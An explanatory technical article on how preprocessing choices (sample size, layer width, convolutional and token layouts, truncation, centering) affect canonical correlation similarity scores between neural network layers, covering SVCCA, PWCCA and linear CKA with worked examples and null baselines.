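# How preprocessing changes canonical correlation scores between neural network layers

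## What a canonical correlation score measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for finding what two sets of variables have in common. It finds a linear combination of each set (a weighted sum, such as twice one variable minus three times another) so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936. According to *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026), his examples were the reading and arithmetic scores of schoolchildren and the prices and quantities of related commodities.

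Since 2017, researchers have also used CCA to compare neural networks. A network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for every input. To compare two layers, researchers treat the neurons in each layer as a set of variables and usually reduce the CCA result to one similarity score between 0 and 1. CCA is one of several steps in computing this score, and changing one step can produce a different score for the same two layers.

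### Why compare layers

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, brought canonical correlation analysis to deep networks, partly to study how they learn. They compared every layer at successive points during training with every layer of the finished network, and found that the layers nearest the input broadly settled into their final form first. This suggested that training could take less computation by updating only the higher layers once the lower ones had settled. They also compared networks that had started from different random weights, and networks of different design. The lower layers of a plain convolutional network (an image network that applies the same small filters across the picture) looked noticeably similar to those of a residual network (one with shortcuts around its layers), but the higher layers looked progressively less similar.

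Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained two groups of five identically built networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They trained one group on the true labels and the other on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. Both groups fitted their training data almost perfectly, so training loss alone would not have distinguished them, but in the later layers the networks trained on true labels were considerably more alike than those trained on shuffled labels.

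Comparing two networks' outputs would not show whether their inner layers are similar. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that two networks can behave alike while their inner layers differ. They also list other uses for comparing layers, such as checking how well a small network has learned from a larger one and choosing networks to combine in an ensemble.

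### From neurons to subspaces

The numbering of neurons within a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) is arbitrary. If two neurons in the same hidden layer of a trained network, say neurons 17 and 40, are swapped along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes exactly the same function. Two layers therefore can't be meaningfully compared by pairing the first neuron of one with the first neuron of the other, the second with the second, and so on.

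In many networks, the scale of a neuron's activations is also arbitrary. A rectified linear unit, a common kind of neuron, passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles its activations but again leaves the network's function unchanged. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, concludes that hidden activations describe a network plus one of many equivalent ways of writing it down. There is no reason to expect two training runs to arrive at the same one. Morcos and colleagues say this lack of neuron-to-neuron alignment makes a naive comparison between different networks impossible.

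CCA avoids the problem by comparing whole layers instead of individual neurons. The researcher runs both networks on the same $n$ examples and records each layer in an activation matrix, with one row per example and one column per neuron. Raghu and colleagues represent each neuron by its column, a vector of its responses to all $n$ examples. They represent a layer by the span of its neurons' vectors, which is the set of all linear combinations of those vectors.

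This definition lets us compare layers of different widths. A layer of 64 neurons and a layer of 512 both span subspaces of the same $n$-dimensional space, so we can measure how those subspaces lie relative to each other, provided the rows of the two tables refer to the same examples in the same order. The definition also makes any similarity between two layers specific to the examples used. Raghu and colleagues intended this, since they cared about how a neuron represents features of, say, natural images, and not how it responds to random data.

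Morcos and colleagues put neurons in rows and examples in columns, so their formulas are transposes of the ones below. They warn that "activation vector" in the literature can mean either one neuron's outputs over many inputs, which is how they use it, or many neurons' outputs on one input.

### The computation

Let $X$ be the $n \times p_1$ activation matrix of the first layer and $Y$ the $n \times p_2$ activation matrix of the second, with $p_1 \le p_2$. We first center both matrices by subtracting each neuron's mean over the examples, so that every column sums to zero. The correlation between two centered vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

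Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define the $i$-th canonical correlation as

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Xw_i\perp Xw_j\ \text{ and }\ Yv_i\perp Yv_j\ \text{ for all } j<i .$$

Here $w_i$ holds one weight for each neuron of the first layer and $v_i$ one for each neuron of the second, so $Xw_i$ and $Yv_i$ are linear combinations of neurons. The constraint requires each new combination to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer. Without it, every round would return the same best pair. If no neuron is an exact linear combination of others in its layer, the procedure yields $p_1$ correlations, sorted from highest to lowest. None is negative, because flipping the sign of $w_i$ would turn a negative correlation into a higher, positive one.

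In practice nobody runs this search round by round, because linear algebra gives all the answers at once:

1. Center $X$ and $Y$.
2. Find an orthonormal basis for each span: a matrix $Q_X$ whose columns have length 1, stand at right angles to one another and span the same subspace as the columns of $X$, and likewise $Q_Y$ for $Y$. The QR decomposition, a standard routine, supplies one by factoring $X$ into $Q_X R_X$, where $R_X$ is an invertible square matrix.
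3. Multiply to get $M=Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$. Its entries are the cosines between the basis vectors of one layer and those of the other.
4. Take the singular values of $M$. They are the canonical correlations.

The last step needs a reason. Any combination $Xw$ equals $Q_X a$ with $a=R_X w$, and because the columns of $Q_X$ are orthonormal, $Q_X a$ has the same length as $a$. The same holds for $Yv=Q_Y b$. The correlation to maximize therefore becomes

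$$\frac{a^{\mathsf T} M\, b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

and the largest value this can take is, by definition, the largest singular value of $M$. With the first pair fixed and every later $a$ and $b$ at right angles to the earlier ones, the maximum is the second singular value, and so on.

Raghu et al. and Morcos et al. write the calculation in terms of the covariance matrices within and between the layers. Morcos et al. take the singular values of $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$. This is the same calculation because the columns of $X(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1/2}$ form an orthonormal basis for the span of $X$.

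This second way of computing the correlations also shows that they are the cosines of the canonical angles between two subspaces. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a mathematical review, defines them this way and shows that they don't depend on the choice of orthogonal basis. Camille Jordan had described these angles in 1875, according to *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019), sixty years before Hotelling used them in statistics. If an angle is zero, the correlation is 1 and the subspaces share a direction. The number of zero angles equals the dimension of the subspaces' intersection.

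### What remixing the neurons leaves unchanged

Replacing $X$ by $XA$, where $A$ is an invertible square matrix, is an invertible linear transformation. Each new neuron is a linear combination of the old ones, and the old neurons can be recovered from the new ones in the same way. Reordering the neurons and rescaling each one by a nonzero factor are special cases.

The canonical correlations do not move. Every column of $XA$ is a linear combination of columns of $X$, and since $A$ has an inverse, every column of $X$ is also a linear combination of columns of $XA$. The two matrices have the same span. Two orthonormal bases of one subspace differ only by an orthogonal matrix $B$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), so $Q_{XA}=Q_XB$ and

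$$Q_{XA}^{\mathsf T}Q_Y=B^{\mathsf T}Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y=B^{\mathsf T}M .$$

$B^{\mathsf T}M$ and $M$ have the same singular values because multiplying by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change them. Kornblith and colleagues give the matrix as $B=R_XAR_{XA}^{-1}$ and verify that $B^{\mathsf T}B$ is the identity. The same argument applies to $Y$. Adding a constant to a neuron's activations has no effect either, because centering removes it. The appendix to the original SVCCA paper claims only invariance to orthonormal transformations and to scaling.

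The property suits neural networks because a layer's output usually goes into another linear step. If the next layer multiplies its input $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, then replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ gives the same result. Raghu and colleagues therefore chose to ignore invertible linear transformations. Kornblith and colleagues disagree, arguing that training is sensitive to them.

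### An example with four inputs

A case with four examples and two neurons in each layer is small enough to check by hand. The numbers here are invented, and every column already sums to zero.

| Example | Layer X, neuron 1 | Layer X, neuron 2 | Layer Y, neuron 1 | Layer Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.683 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.183 |
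| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.183 |

Four examples give vectors with four coordinates, but centering uses up one dimension, so everything happens in ordinary three-dimensional space. Call its axes $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. Layer X spans $e_1$ and $e_2$. Layer Y spans $e_1$ and a vector $f$ that leans out of the first plane, at 60 degrees to $e_2$ and at right angles to $e_1$. All four columns have length 1 and the two within each layer are perpendicular, so the activation matrices serve as their own orthonormal bases and

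$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.5, the cosines of 0 and 60 degrees. Their average, mean CCA, is 0.75. Kornblith and colleagues also report the average of the squared correlations, which is $(1+0.25)/2=0.625$. They show that this is the share of variance in the orthonormal basis of X that a linear regression on Y explains. Here the regression explains all of the variance in $e_1$ and a quarter of that in $e_2$.

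If we remix layer Y so that its first neuron outputs $e_1+f$ and its second outputs $e_1-f$, no neuron of Y matches a neuron of X any longer. Ignoring signs, each neuron of Y has a correlation of about 0.71 with the first neuron of X and 0.35 with the second. The canonical correlations are still 1 and 0.5, as the proof implies.

Shrinking the second neuron of the original Y by a factor of 1,000 leaves that direction with about a millionth of the layer's variance, but the canonical correlations are still 1 and 0.5. The low-variance direction counts as much in the average as the high-variance one. Much of the disagreement over these scores is about whether it should, and several of the steps that researchers add around CCA are meant to reduce the weight of such directions or drop them.

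The correlation of 1 is also somewhat suspect. Centered activations on four examples lie in a three-dimensional space, where any two planes through the origin share at least a line. Any two layers with two independent neurons each would therefore have a first correlation of 1 and a mean CCA of at least 0.5 on four examples, even if the layers were unrelated. Karakasis and Saad make the general point that a high canonical correlation shows agreement between some combination of one set of variables and some combination of the other. It does not show that the two sets share anything concrete, because the agreement can result from the freedom to choose the combinations.

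### The steps around the correlation

Published scores rarely come from CCA alone. The full pipeline has six steps, of which the third and fourth are optional:

1. Collect: run both networks on the same examples and record the two layers as activation matrices.
2. Center: subtract each neuron's mean over the examples.
3. Rescale: divide each neuron by its standard deviation, for instance, or the whole matrix by a single number.
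4. Truncate: keep only a layer's leading principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most.
5. Correlate: compute the canonical correlations.
6. Average: combine them into one score.

The invariance proof applies to step 5, and only if the span stays the same. Rescaling each neuron separately doesn't change the correlations if they are computed directly afterward. But if truncation comes in between, the rescaling can change which directions have high variance and therefore which ones are kept. When it does, the correlations describe a different pair of subspaces. Kornblith and colleagues therefore list the truncated method as invariant to invertible linear transformations only if the retained subspace, the span of the kept directions, stays the same.

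Three methods recur in this literature. SVCCA (singular vector CCA; Raghu et al., 2017) reduces each layer to its highest-variance directions, computes the canonical correlations, and averages the correlations without weighting. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA; Morcos et al., 2018) replaces that average with a weighted one, in which a correlation counts for more if its direction accounts for more of one layer's activations. Linear CKA (linear centered kernel alignment; Kornblith et al., 2019) is a separate similarity score that gives more weight to high-variance directions in both layers.

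CKA has since replaced canonical correlation for many uses. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a paper on making trained models forget data, describes SVCCA as largely superseded for comparing networks that started from different random weights. The paper still reports SVCCA scores, and they showed the models that had undergone forgetting as closer to a model retrained without the data than CKA did.

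Researchers still apply SVCCA to language models. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, used a variant to compare attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine how much each word draws on the others. They recorded each head's activations while the model wrote answers to a set of questions, then averaged them over the words of each answer to get a matrix with one row per question. They truncated and correlated these matrices as usual, and linked the most similar heads into a network. Models whose heads formed tight clusters with short paths between them tended to do better on a reasoning benchmark.

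Instead of averaging the correlations in the last step, as the 2017 recipe does, Huang and colleagues apply the Fisher transformation, which grows steeply near 1, to each correlation and add up the results. A correlation of 0.99 contributes nearly five times as much to this total as one of 0.5, compared with about twice as much in a plain average. The total can exceed 1 and tends to rise with the number of directions kept after truncation, so it can't be compared with an ordinary SVCCA score.

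## How many examples and how many neurons go into the comparison

The first step of the pipeline, collecting activations, fixes the number of examples, $n$, and the number of neurons in each layer. These numbers alone can raise the score of two unrelated layers above zero, because CCA finds stronger chance correlations when there are many neurons and few examples. The score a pipeline gives to unrelated layers is its null baseline. A reported similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how far above that baseline it is.

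### The score of two unrelated layers

The null baseline for the average squared canonical correlation has a simple formula. Let the two centered layers have widths $p_1\le p_2$, with $p_2\le n-1$, the number of dimensions left after centering. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $M=Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$. The squared singular values of any matrix have the same sum as its squared entries, so we only need the expected squared entries of $M$.

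1. Take one column $q$ of $Q_X$. The squared entries in its row of $M$ add up to the squared length of $q$'s projection onto the span of layer Y.
2. Choose $n-1$ perpendicular axes so that the first $p_2$ of them span layer Y. Since $q$ has length 1, its squared coordinates along all the axes add up to 1.
3. If the layers are unrelated, $q$ favors no axis over another. Each squared coordinate averages $1/(n-1)$, and the $p_2$ coordinates inside Y's span together average $p_2/(n-1)$.
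4. $Q_X$ has $p_1$ columns, so the squared canonical correlations add up to $p_1p_2/(n-1)$ on average. Dividing by their number gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i^2\right]=\frac{p_2}{n-1}.$$

The smaller width cancels. Comparing a 10-neuron layer with a 500-neuron layer has the same floor as comparing two 500-neuron layers.

Independent Gaussian noise satisfies step 3 exactly. Real activations are not Gaussian, but the formula also holds if we take two real layers and randomly shuffle the rows of one, as in a permutation test, so that each example in one layer is paired with a random example in the other. For any two centered vectors of length 1, randomly shuffling the entries of one gives an average squared correlation of $1/(n-1)$, whatever the distribution of the entries. In that average, the squared terms contribute $1/n$ and the cross terms contribute $1/(n(n-1))$.

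*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves a closely related result. For two independent sets of uncorrelated neurons with variance 1, the squared covariances between the sets add up to $d_xd_y/(n-1)$ on average, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the widths. On a fixed set of examples, wider models therefore look more similar simply because they are wider, an effect the paper calls the width confounder. Linear CKA has the same problem, with a floor that grows roughly as width divided by number of examples. Scores that compare only which examples are each other's $k$ nearest neighbors have a floor of $k/(n-1)$, and researchers can choose $k$ and hold it fixed across models.

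The invented layers in the previous section's worked example scored no higher than unrelated layers would on average. With two neurons per layer and four examples, the expected mean squared correlation for unrelated layers is 2/3, and the invented layers scored 0.625. The expected plain average is 0.75, because the first correlation is always 1 and the second averages 0.5, and the invented layers also scored 0.75.

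### A check against random numbers

Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is the code repository for the papers that introduced SVCCA and PWCCA. Its introductory tutorial, hosted on notebook.community, runs CCA on independent Gaussian numbers in place of activations. With 2,000 examples, a layer of 50 fake neurons and one of 100 had a mean CCA of 0.2074. With 10,000 examples, two layers of 500 had a mean CCA of 0.1906.

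The formula gives $100/1{,}999$ and $500/9{,}999$, both about 0.050. The square root of that is 0.224, somewhat above both results because they are plain averages. A plain average is always below the root mean square unless all the values are equal, and the gap grows as the values spread out.

Random matrix theory predicts that the squared canonical correlations between large independent matrices follow the Wachter distribution when the matrices have fewer neurons in total than examples. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) traces this distribution to work published in 1980. For 50 and 100 neurons on 2,000 examples, the predicted correlations range from about 0.07 to about 0.37. For two layers of 500 neurons on 10,000 examples, they range from 0 to about 0.44. The wider spread explains the lower mean, and averaging over the second distribution gives 0.191, the value the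 tutorial found. The 20 highest correlations in the tutorial's second run averaged 0.41, so a researcher who reported only the highest few would have found fairly high similarity in pure noise.

The same curve gives the baseline for mean CCA at any ratio of examples to neurons. These values are for two unrelated layers of equal width:

| Examples per neuron | Mean squared correlation | Mean CCA |
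|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The tutorial recommends using 5 to 10 times as many examples as neurons. This is better treated as a minimum, because unrelated layers still have a mean CCA between 0.27 and 0.39 at those ratios, and lowering that baseline to 0.1 takes about 70 examples per neuron. The tutorial also recommends computing a baseline with the same number of examples and judging results against it, which protects against spurious similarity better than the ratio does.

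The width in the formula is the number of directions each layer has when CCA is computed, after any truncation. In the tutorial, cutting both 500-neuron noise layers to 20 directions lowered their mean CCA from 0.19 to 0.035. Part of truncation's effect on a score therefore comes from leaving CCA fewer directions to combine, not from removing noise from the network.

Genuine similarity does not make the inflation go away. Suppose two layers of 500 neurons share exactly 100 directions and are otherwise unrelated. With unlimited data, their mean squared correlation would be $100/500=0.2$. On $n$ examples, the remaining 400 directions of each layer meet at random in the remaining $n-101$ dimensions, so the expected score is

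$$\frac{1}{500}\left(100+\frac{400\times 400}{n-101}\right).$$

The score is 0.23 on 10,000 examples and 0.56 on 1,000. Subtracting the floor doesn't correct the score. The floor at 1,000 examples is 0.50, so subtracting it would leave only 0.06. That is too low because the shared directions already have a correlation of 1, which chance can't raise.

### When the width reaches the number of examples

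The tutorial also compared two 100-neuron noise layers on 101 to 10,000 examples. With 101 examples, the formula gives $100/100=1$, a perfect score, even though the layers contain only random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score with CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations has the same problem.

Theorem 1 of *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* concerns two activation matrices $X$ and $Y$, each with $n$ rows (one per example) and $p$ columns (one per neuron). Both matrices have rank $n$, meaning their rows are linearly independent, which requires $p\ge n$. Suppose multiplying the first layer by any invertible matrix $A$ leaves a similarity score $s$ unchanged, so that $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)$. Then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every third layer $Z$.

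The proof constructs a remixing that turns one layer into the other:

1. If $p>n$, add $p-n$ rows to the bottom of $X$ that are linearly independent and at right angles to all of its existing rows. The result, $X'$, is a square matrix with linearly independent rows, so it has an inverse. If $p=n$, $X$ is already such a matrix.
2. Extend $Y$ to an invertible square matrix $Y'$ in the same way.
3. Let $A=X'^{-1}Y'$. As a product of two invertible matrices, $A$ is invertible, and $X'A=Y'$.
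4. Read off the first $n$ rows of that equation: $XA=Y$.
5. By the assumed invariance, $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$.

The argument does not depend on where the numbers came from. $X$ could be a layer of a trained network and $Y$ a table of random numbers, and the score would not show the difference.

Centering lowers the threshold by one neuron, to $n-1$, because a centered matrix has rank at most $n-1$. A layer that reaches this rank spans every vector whose entries sum to zero. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* shows that the squared canonical correlations are eigenvalues of the product of two projections, one onto each layer's span. If one layer spans the whole centered space, projecting the other layer's centered activations onto it leaves them unchanged, so every direction in the other layer correlates perfectly with some direction in the first.

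Wide layers are common enough for this to matter. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than images in their training set, and they consider it unnatural for a similarity measure to need more examples than training did. They address this by giving up the invariance. Linear CKA is unaffected by rotations and reflections of a layer's activations but not by arbitrary invertible linear transformations, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, although the width confounder still does. When they compared networks of different designs, they ran every method on the CIFAR-10 training images to give the CCA-based methods, which are sensitive to the number of examples, a better chance.

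### Three ways to lay out a convolutional layer

How many neurons a convolutional layer has depends on how we count. Such a layer applies each of its $c$ filters at every position of a grid with $h$ rows and $w$ columns, so one image produces $h\times w\times c$ numbers. CCA needs a table with two dimensions, and researchers have filled it in at least three ways:

- Positions as extra examples. Each filter is a column and each position in each image is a row. Raghu and colleagues use this layout to compare the same layer at different points in training or across training runs.
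- Flattening. Each filter at each position is a separate column, and each image is a row. Raghu and colleagues use this for different layers, whose positions have no natural correspondence.
- Averaging over positions. Each filter is a column holding its average over the grid, and each image is a row. Morcos and colleagues did this in their experiment with shuffled labels.

For two unrelated layers, each with an 8 by 8 grid and 64 filters, on 10,000 images, the formula gives very different floors:

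| Layout | Rows | Columns | Mean squared correlation | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions as examples | 640,000 | 64 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| Flattened | 10,000 | 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Averaged over positions | 10,000 | 64 | 0.006 | 0.07 |

For the same network and images, a mean CCA of 0.5 would be strong evidence of similarity after averaging, but after flattening it would be below what noise produces. With 4,000 images, the flattened layers would have more columns than rows, so by Theorem 1 comparing them would be uninformative.

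The layouts also differ in which changes to a layer affect the score. Flattening lets CCA combine filters across positions, so rearranging the positions in one layer's grid, in the same way for every image, would not change the score. If positions are treated as examples, the same rearrangement would pair rows that no longer correspond, and the score would normally drop. The rearrangement would not change the score after averaging either, because averaging discards all information about where in the image a filter responded. Two layers can therefore match after averaging even if their filters respond in different parts of the image.

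Flattening also takes a lot of computation, since it requires matrices with thousands of rows and columns. Raghu and colleagues reduce the computation by applying a discrete Fourier transform to each filter's grid of activations, which rewrites the grid as a sum of waves. They prove that waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated if the set of images contains every shifted version of each image and the network treats the image edges as joined. CCA can then handle each frequency separately, with only $c$ columns at a time. In the example, this would also lower the floor from 0.41 to 0.006, because CCA could no longer combine frequencies. The lower floor comes from an assumption about the data that natural images satisfy only approximately.

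notebook.community's *002 CCA for Convolutional Layers*, a later tutorial from the same repository, prefers simpler methods. It treats positions as examples if the two grids have the same size. If they don't, it either averages over positions or interpolates the smaller grid until it matches the larger one. The reason it gives for using positions as examples is that each position sees a different patch of the image and so resembles an additional data point.

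The floor of 0.0001 is too low because its derivation assumed that every row adds new information, which is only partly true. When a 3 by 3 filter moves one step sideways, it shares six of its nine inputs with the previous position, and even patches that don't overlap often show the same sky or the same fur. If all 64 positions in an image had identical activations, the matrix would contain each row 64 times. Repeating the rows this way leaves every correlation unchanged, so the floor would be $64/9{,}999$, or about 0.006, the same as with one row per image. Real layers lie between these two cases. If the 64 positions were equivalent to eight independent examples, the floor would be about 0.0008.

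The later tutorial includes a test of stability on two networks trained to read house numbers. With 1,000 images and a 16 by 16 grid, there are 256,000 rows for 64 filters, and leaving out every second row barely changes the result. But because of how the code orders the rows, this removes every second position within each image and keeps all 1,000 images. If neighboring positions are nearly redundant, we would expect the score to change little. Leaving out half of the images would be a harder test.

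Using positions as examples can also raise the similarity score because of padding. Many convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, which may change a filter's activations near the border regardless of the image's content. If this happens in both networks, the border effect alone produces a correlation between them. Flattening avoids this because it centers each position separately, removing that position's average over the images. With positions as examples, centering subtracts only one average per filter, so the difference between border and center remains.

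### Tokens in language models

The same problem arises in one dimension with language models, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce one vector of activations per token at every layer. A researcher can use every token as a row, keep only the last token of each text, or average over each text's tokens. Huang and colleagues averaged over tokens when they compared attention heads.

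Kornblith and colleagues used every token when they compared Transformers they had trained to translate English into German, so their 3,000 sentences gave 75,804 rows. With that many rows, the floor for two unrelated layers of 512 neurons would be 0.007. With one row per sentence, taken from the last token or an average over its tokens, the floor would be 0.17. For layers of 4,096 neurons, a common width in larger models, the floor would be 0.054 with every token. With one row per sentence, these wider layers would have fewer rows than columns, so any two full-rank layers would get a perfect score.

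As with positions, the floor for all tokens is too low. Tokens in a sentence share a topic and a context, so 75,804 tokens count as fewer than 75,804 independent examples. Repeated words reduce the effective number further in the earliest layers. Before the first attention step, a token's activations depend only on the token itself and, in many models, its place in the text, so a thousand occurrences of "the" add very little beyond the first few.

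If each text is kept as one row, that row can hold the last token's activations or the average over all tokens. Both give the same floor, but they describe different things. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activations can draw on the whole text, and they also reflect the word that the model is about to produce. An average includes early tokens, whose activations can draw on only a small part of the text, and it partly cancels differences between individual words. Two models that divide text into tokens differently have no matching rows at the token level, so comparing them requires a common unit such as the word, the sentence or the whole text.

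### When only some of the neurons are available

Using too few examples for the number of neurons inflates the score, but measuring only a sample of a layer's neurons can bias it downward. Neuroscientists face this second problem when they compare a network with a brain area, because they can record from only a small fraction of the cells. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that scores computed from such samples systematically underestimate the similarity of the full populations. Their result covers linear CKA and a version of CCA that keeps only the ten leading principal components of each representation and averages the squared correlations.

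The bias arises because, with few neurons, the sample's leading principal components point in different directions from the population's. High-variance components are affected least. Weaker ones mix with one another until a sample component bears almost no resemblance to the population component it should represent, an effect called eigenvector delocalization. In the simplest case, one strong component sits on a uniform background. If its variance is below a threshold that depends on the ratio of examples to neurons, the sample component is hardly closer to the true one than a random direction. Kang and colleagues found that showing more stimuli had little effect on the leading components, but recording more neurons had a large effect.

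A test of the theory used ResNet-18, a standard artificial network for images. It compared the activations of a full layer with small samples of the same layer, made from random mixtures of its neurons. The correct linear CKA was known to be 1, but the score fell far short when few neurons were sampled, as the theory predicted.

Sampling can also change which of two models looks more similar to a brain. Kang and colleagues constructed a case with 200 stimuli and 30 recorded neurons. One model matched the simulated brain mainly on its three strongest components, and the other on the next three. The second model scored higher on the full population, but sampling degraded its weaker components more, so the first model scored higher in the sample. The example doesn't show how often published rankings are wrong. In recordings from V2, a visual area of the primate brain, the researchers used 20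 of the 103 available neurons and estimated the score for the full population. The estimates were consistently higher than the raw scores, but unlike in the simulations, the true values aren't known, so the estimates can't be checked.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) studies the corresponding bias in CKA and proposes an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both examples and neurons.

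For CCA, the direction of the bias depends on the truncation step. If we compare a random sample of a layer's neurons with the whole layer, without truncating either, every canonical correlation is 1 because each sampled neuron is also in the whole layer. If we first reduce both to ten principal components, the score can fall well below 1, for the reason Kang and colleagues give. Someone who drops neurons at random to lower the $p_2/(n-1)$ floor and then runs SVCCA may therefore replace an inflated score with one that is too low.

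## Centering and rescaling the activations

The next step is to center the activations, which the formulas so far have assumed. Without centering, two unrelated layers can appear to share a direction because their neurons have nonzero means. Rescaling, an optional step after centering, changes how much of a layer's variance each neuron accounts for. This doesn't affect CCA on its own, but it does affect truncation, PWCCA and linear CKA.

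### A shared direction that isn't there

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) never outputs a negative number, so if it responds to any example at all, its mean is positive. Suppose its input follows a standard normal distribution. Its output then has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40, a mean square of 1/2 and a variance of $1/2-1/(2\pi)$, about 0.34. Two such neurons with independent inputs have a correlation of zero. But if we skip centering and take the cosine of the angle between their raw activation vectors, we get

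$$\frac{(1/\sqrt{2\pi})^2}{1/2}=\frac{1}{\pi}\approx 0.32 .$$

Both vectors lean toward the constant vector, whose entries are all 1, and therefore toward each other.

The effect is much stronger in a wide layer. The average of 100 independent ReLU neurons is nearly the same for every example, so in both layers CCA can find a combination of neurons that almost equals the constant vector. We can calculate the resulting correlation in the limit of infinitely many examples. Let $\mu_X$ be the vector of neuron means in layer X and $\Sigma_X$ the covariance matrix of its neurons, and let $\mu_Y$ and $\Sigma_Y$ be the same quantities for layer Y.

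1. Within layer X, uncentered CCA uses the average products $\Sigma_X+\mu_X\mu_X^{\mathsf T}$ in place of the covariances $\Sigma_X$.
2. The covariances between unrelated layers are zero, but the average products are $\mu_X\mu_Y^{\mathsf T}$. This matrix has rank 1, so there is exactly one nonzero correlation.
3. Define $s_X=\mu_X^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_X^{-1}\mu_X$. If the neurons within the layer are uncorrelated, this is each neuron's squared mean divided by its variance, summed over the neurons.
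4. By the Sherman–Morrison formula for inverting such a matrix, the one false correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_X}{1+s_X}\cdot\frac{s_Y}{1+s_Y}},$$

which is simply $s/(1+s)$ if both layers have the same $s$.

Each of our ReLU neurons adds $1/(\pi-1)$, about 0.47, to $s$. For two unrelated layers of equal width, this gives:

| Neurons per layer | $s$ | False correlation | Added to the mean over all directions | Added to the mean over five directions |
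|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.32 | – |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 46.7 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 233 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

The last column applies if a researcher truncates each uncentered layer to five directions before running CCA. The nearly constant direction is always kept because it has by far the largest sum of squares. In the layer of 100 neurons, it accounts for about a third of the total, about 48 times as much as any other direction. Failing to center the layers causes an error of 0.01 without truncation, which is too small to notice, but truncating to five directions makes the error 20 times as large.

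Omitting centering distorts linear CKA most, because linear CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions and an uncentered mean counts as variance. For the same two unrelated layers of 100 neurons, uncentered linear CKA would be 0.92 instead of the correct 0.

### What an uncentered truncation keeps

Failing to center the activations before truncation can also distort the score by changing which directions are kept, even if the CCA step later recenters the data. Researchers usually truncate with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which a matrix has the largest sum of squares. These are the directions of highest variance if the matrix is centered, but otherwise the leading direction may reflect the mean.

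Suppose the five highest-variance directions of two layers match perfectly and everything else in the layers is unrelated. If we center both layers and keep five directions, the score is 1. If we don't center them, and each layer has a large mean that points away from those five directions, the SVD keeps the mean direction and only four of the matching ones. If the CCA step then recenters the data, only small, unrelated variation remains along the mean direction, and the score falls to 0.8. If the CCA step doesn't recenter, the two mean directions falsely appear correlated, and the score is close to 1 again. This false correlation offsets the loss of the fifth matching direction here, but it would add 0.2 to the score for unrelated layers.

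A single neuron with a large mean can distort the score even more when a variance cut-off, such as 99%, determines how many directions are kept. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1. One neuron has a mean of 100 and the others have a mean of zero. After centering, a 99% cut-off keeps 99 directions. Without centering, the total mean square is 10,100, and the neuron with the large mean supplies 10,001 of it, or 99.02%, so the cut-off keeps only one direction. Two unrelated layers of this kind would then score almost 1 if CCA didn't recenter the data, and if it did, CCA would compare only the small fluctuations of one neuron in each layer.

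Centering does not help when a neuron has unusually large variance. If that neuron had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, it would supply 99.02% of the variance in the centered layer, and the cut-off would again keep only one direction. The researcher then has to decide whether the neuron's scale is meaningful or should be removed by rescaling.

### Where the papers and the code center

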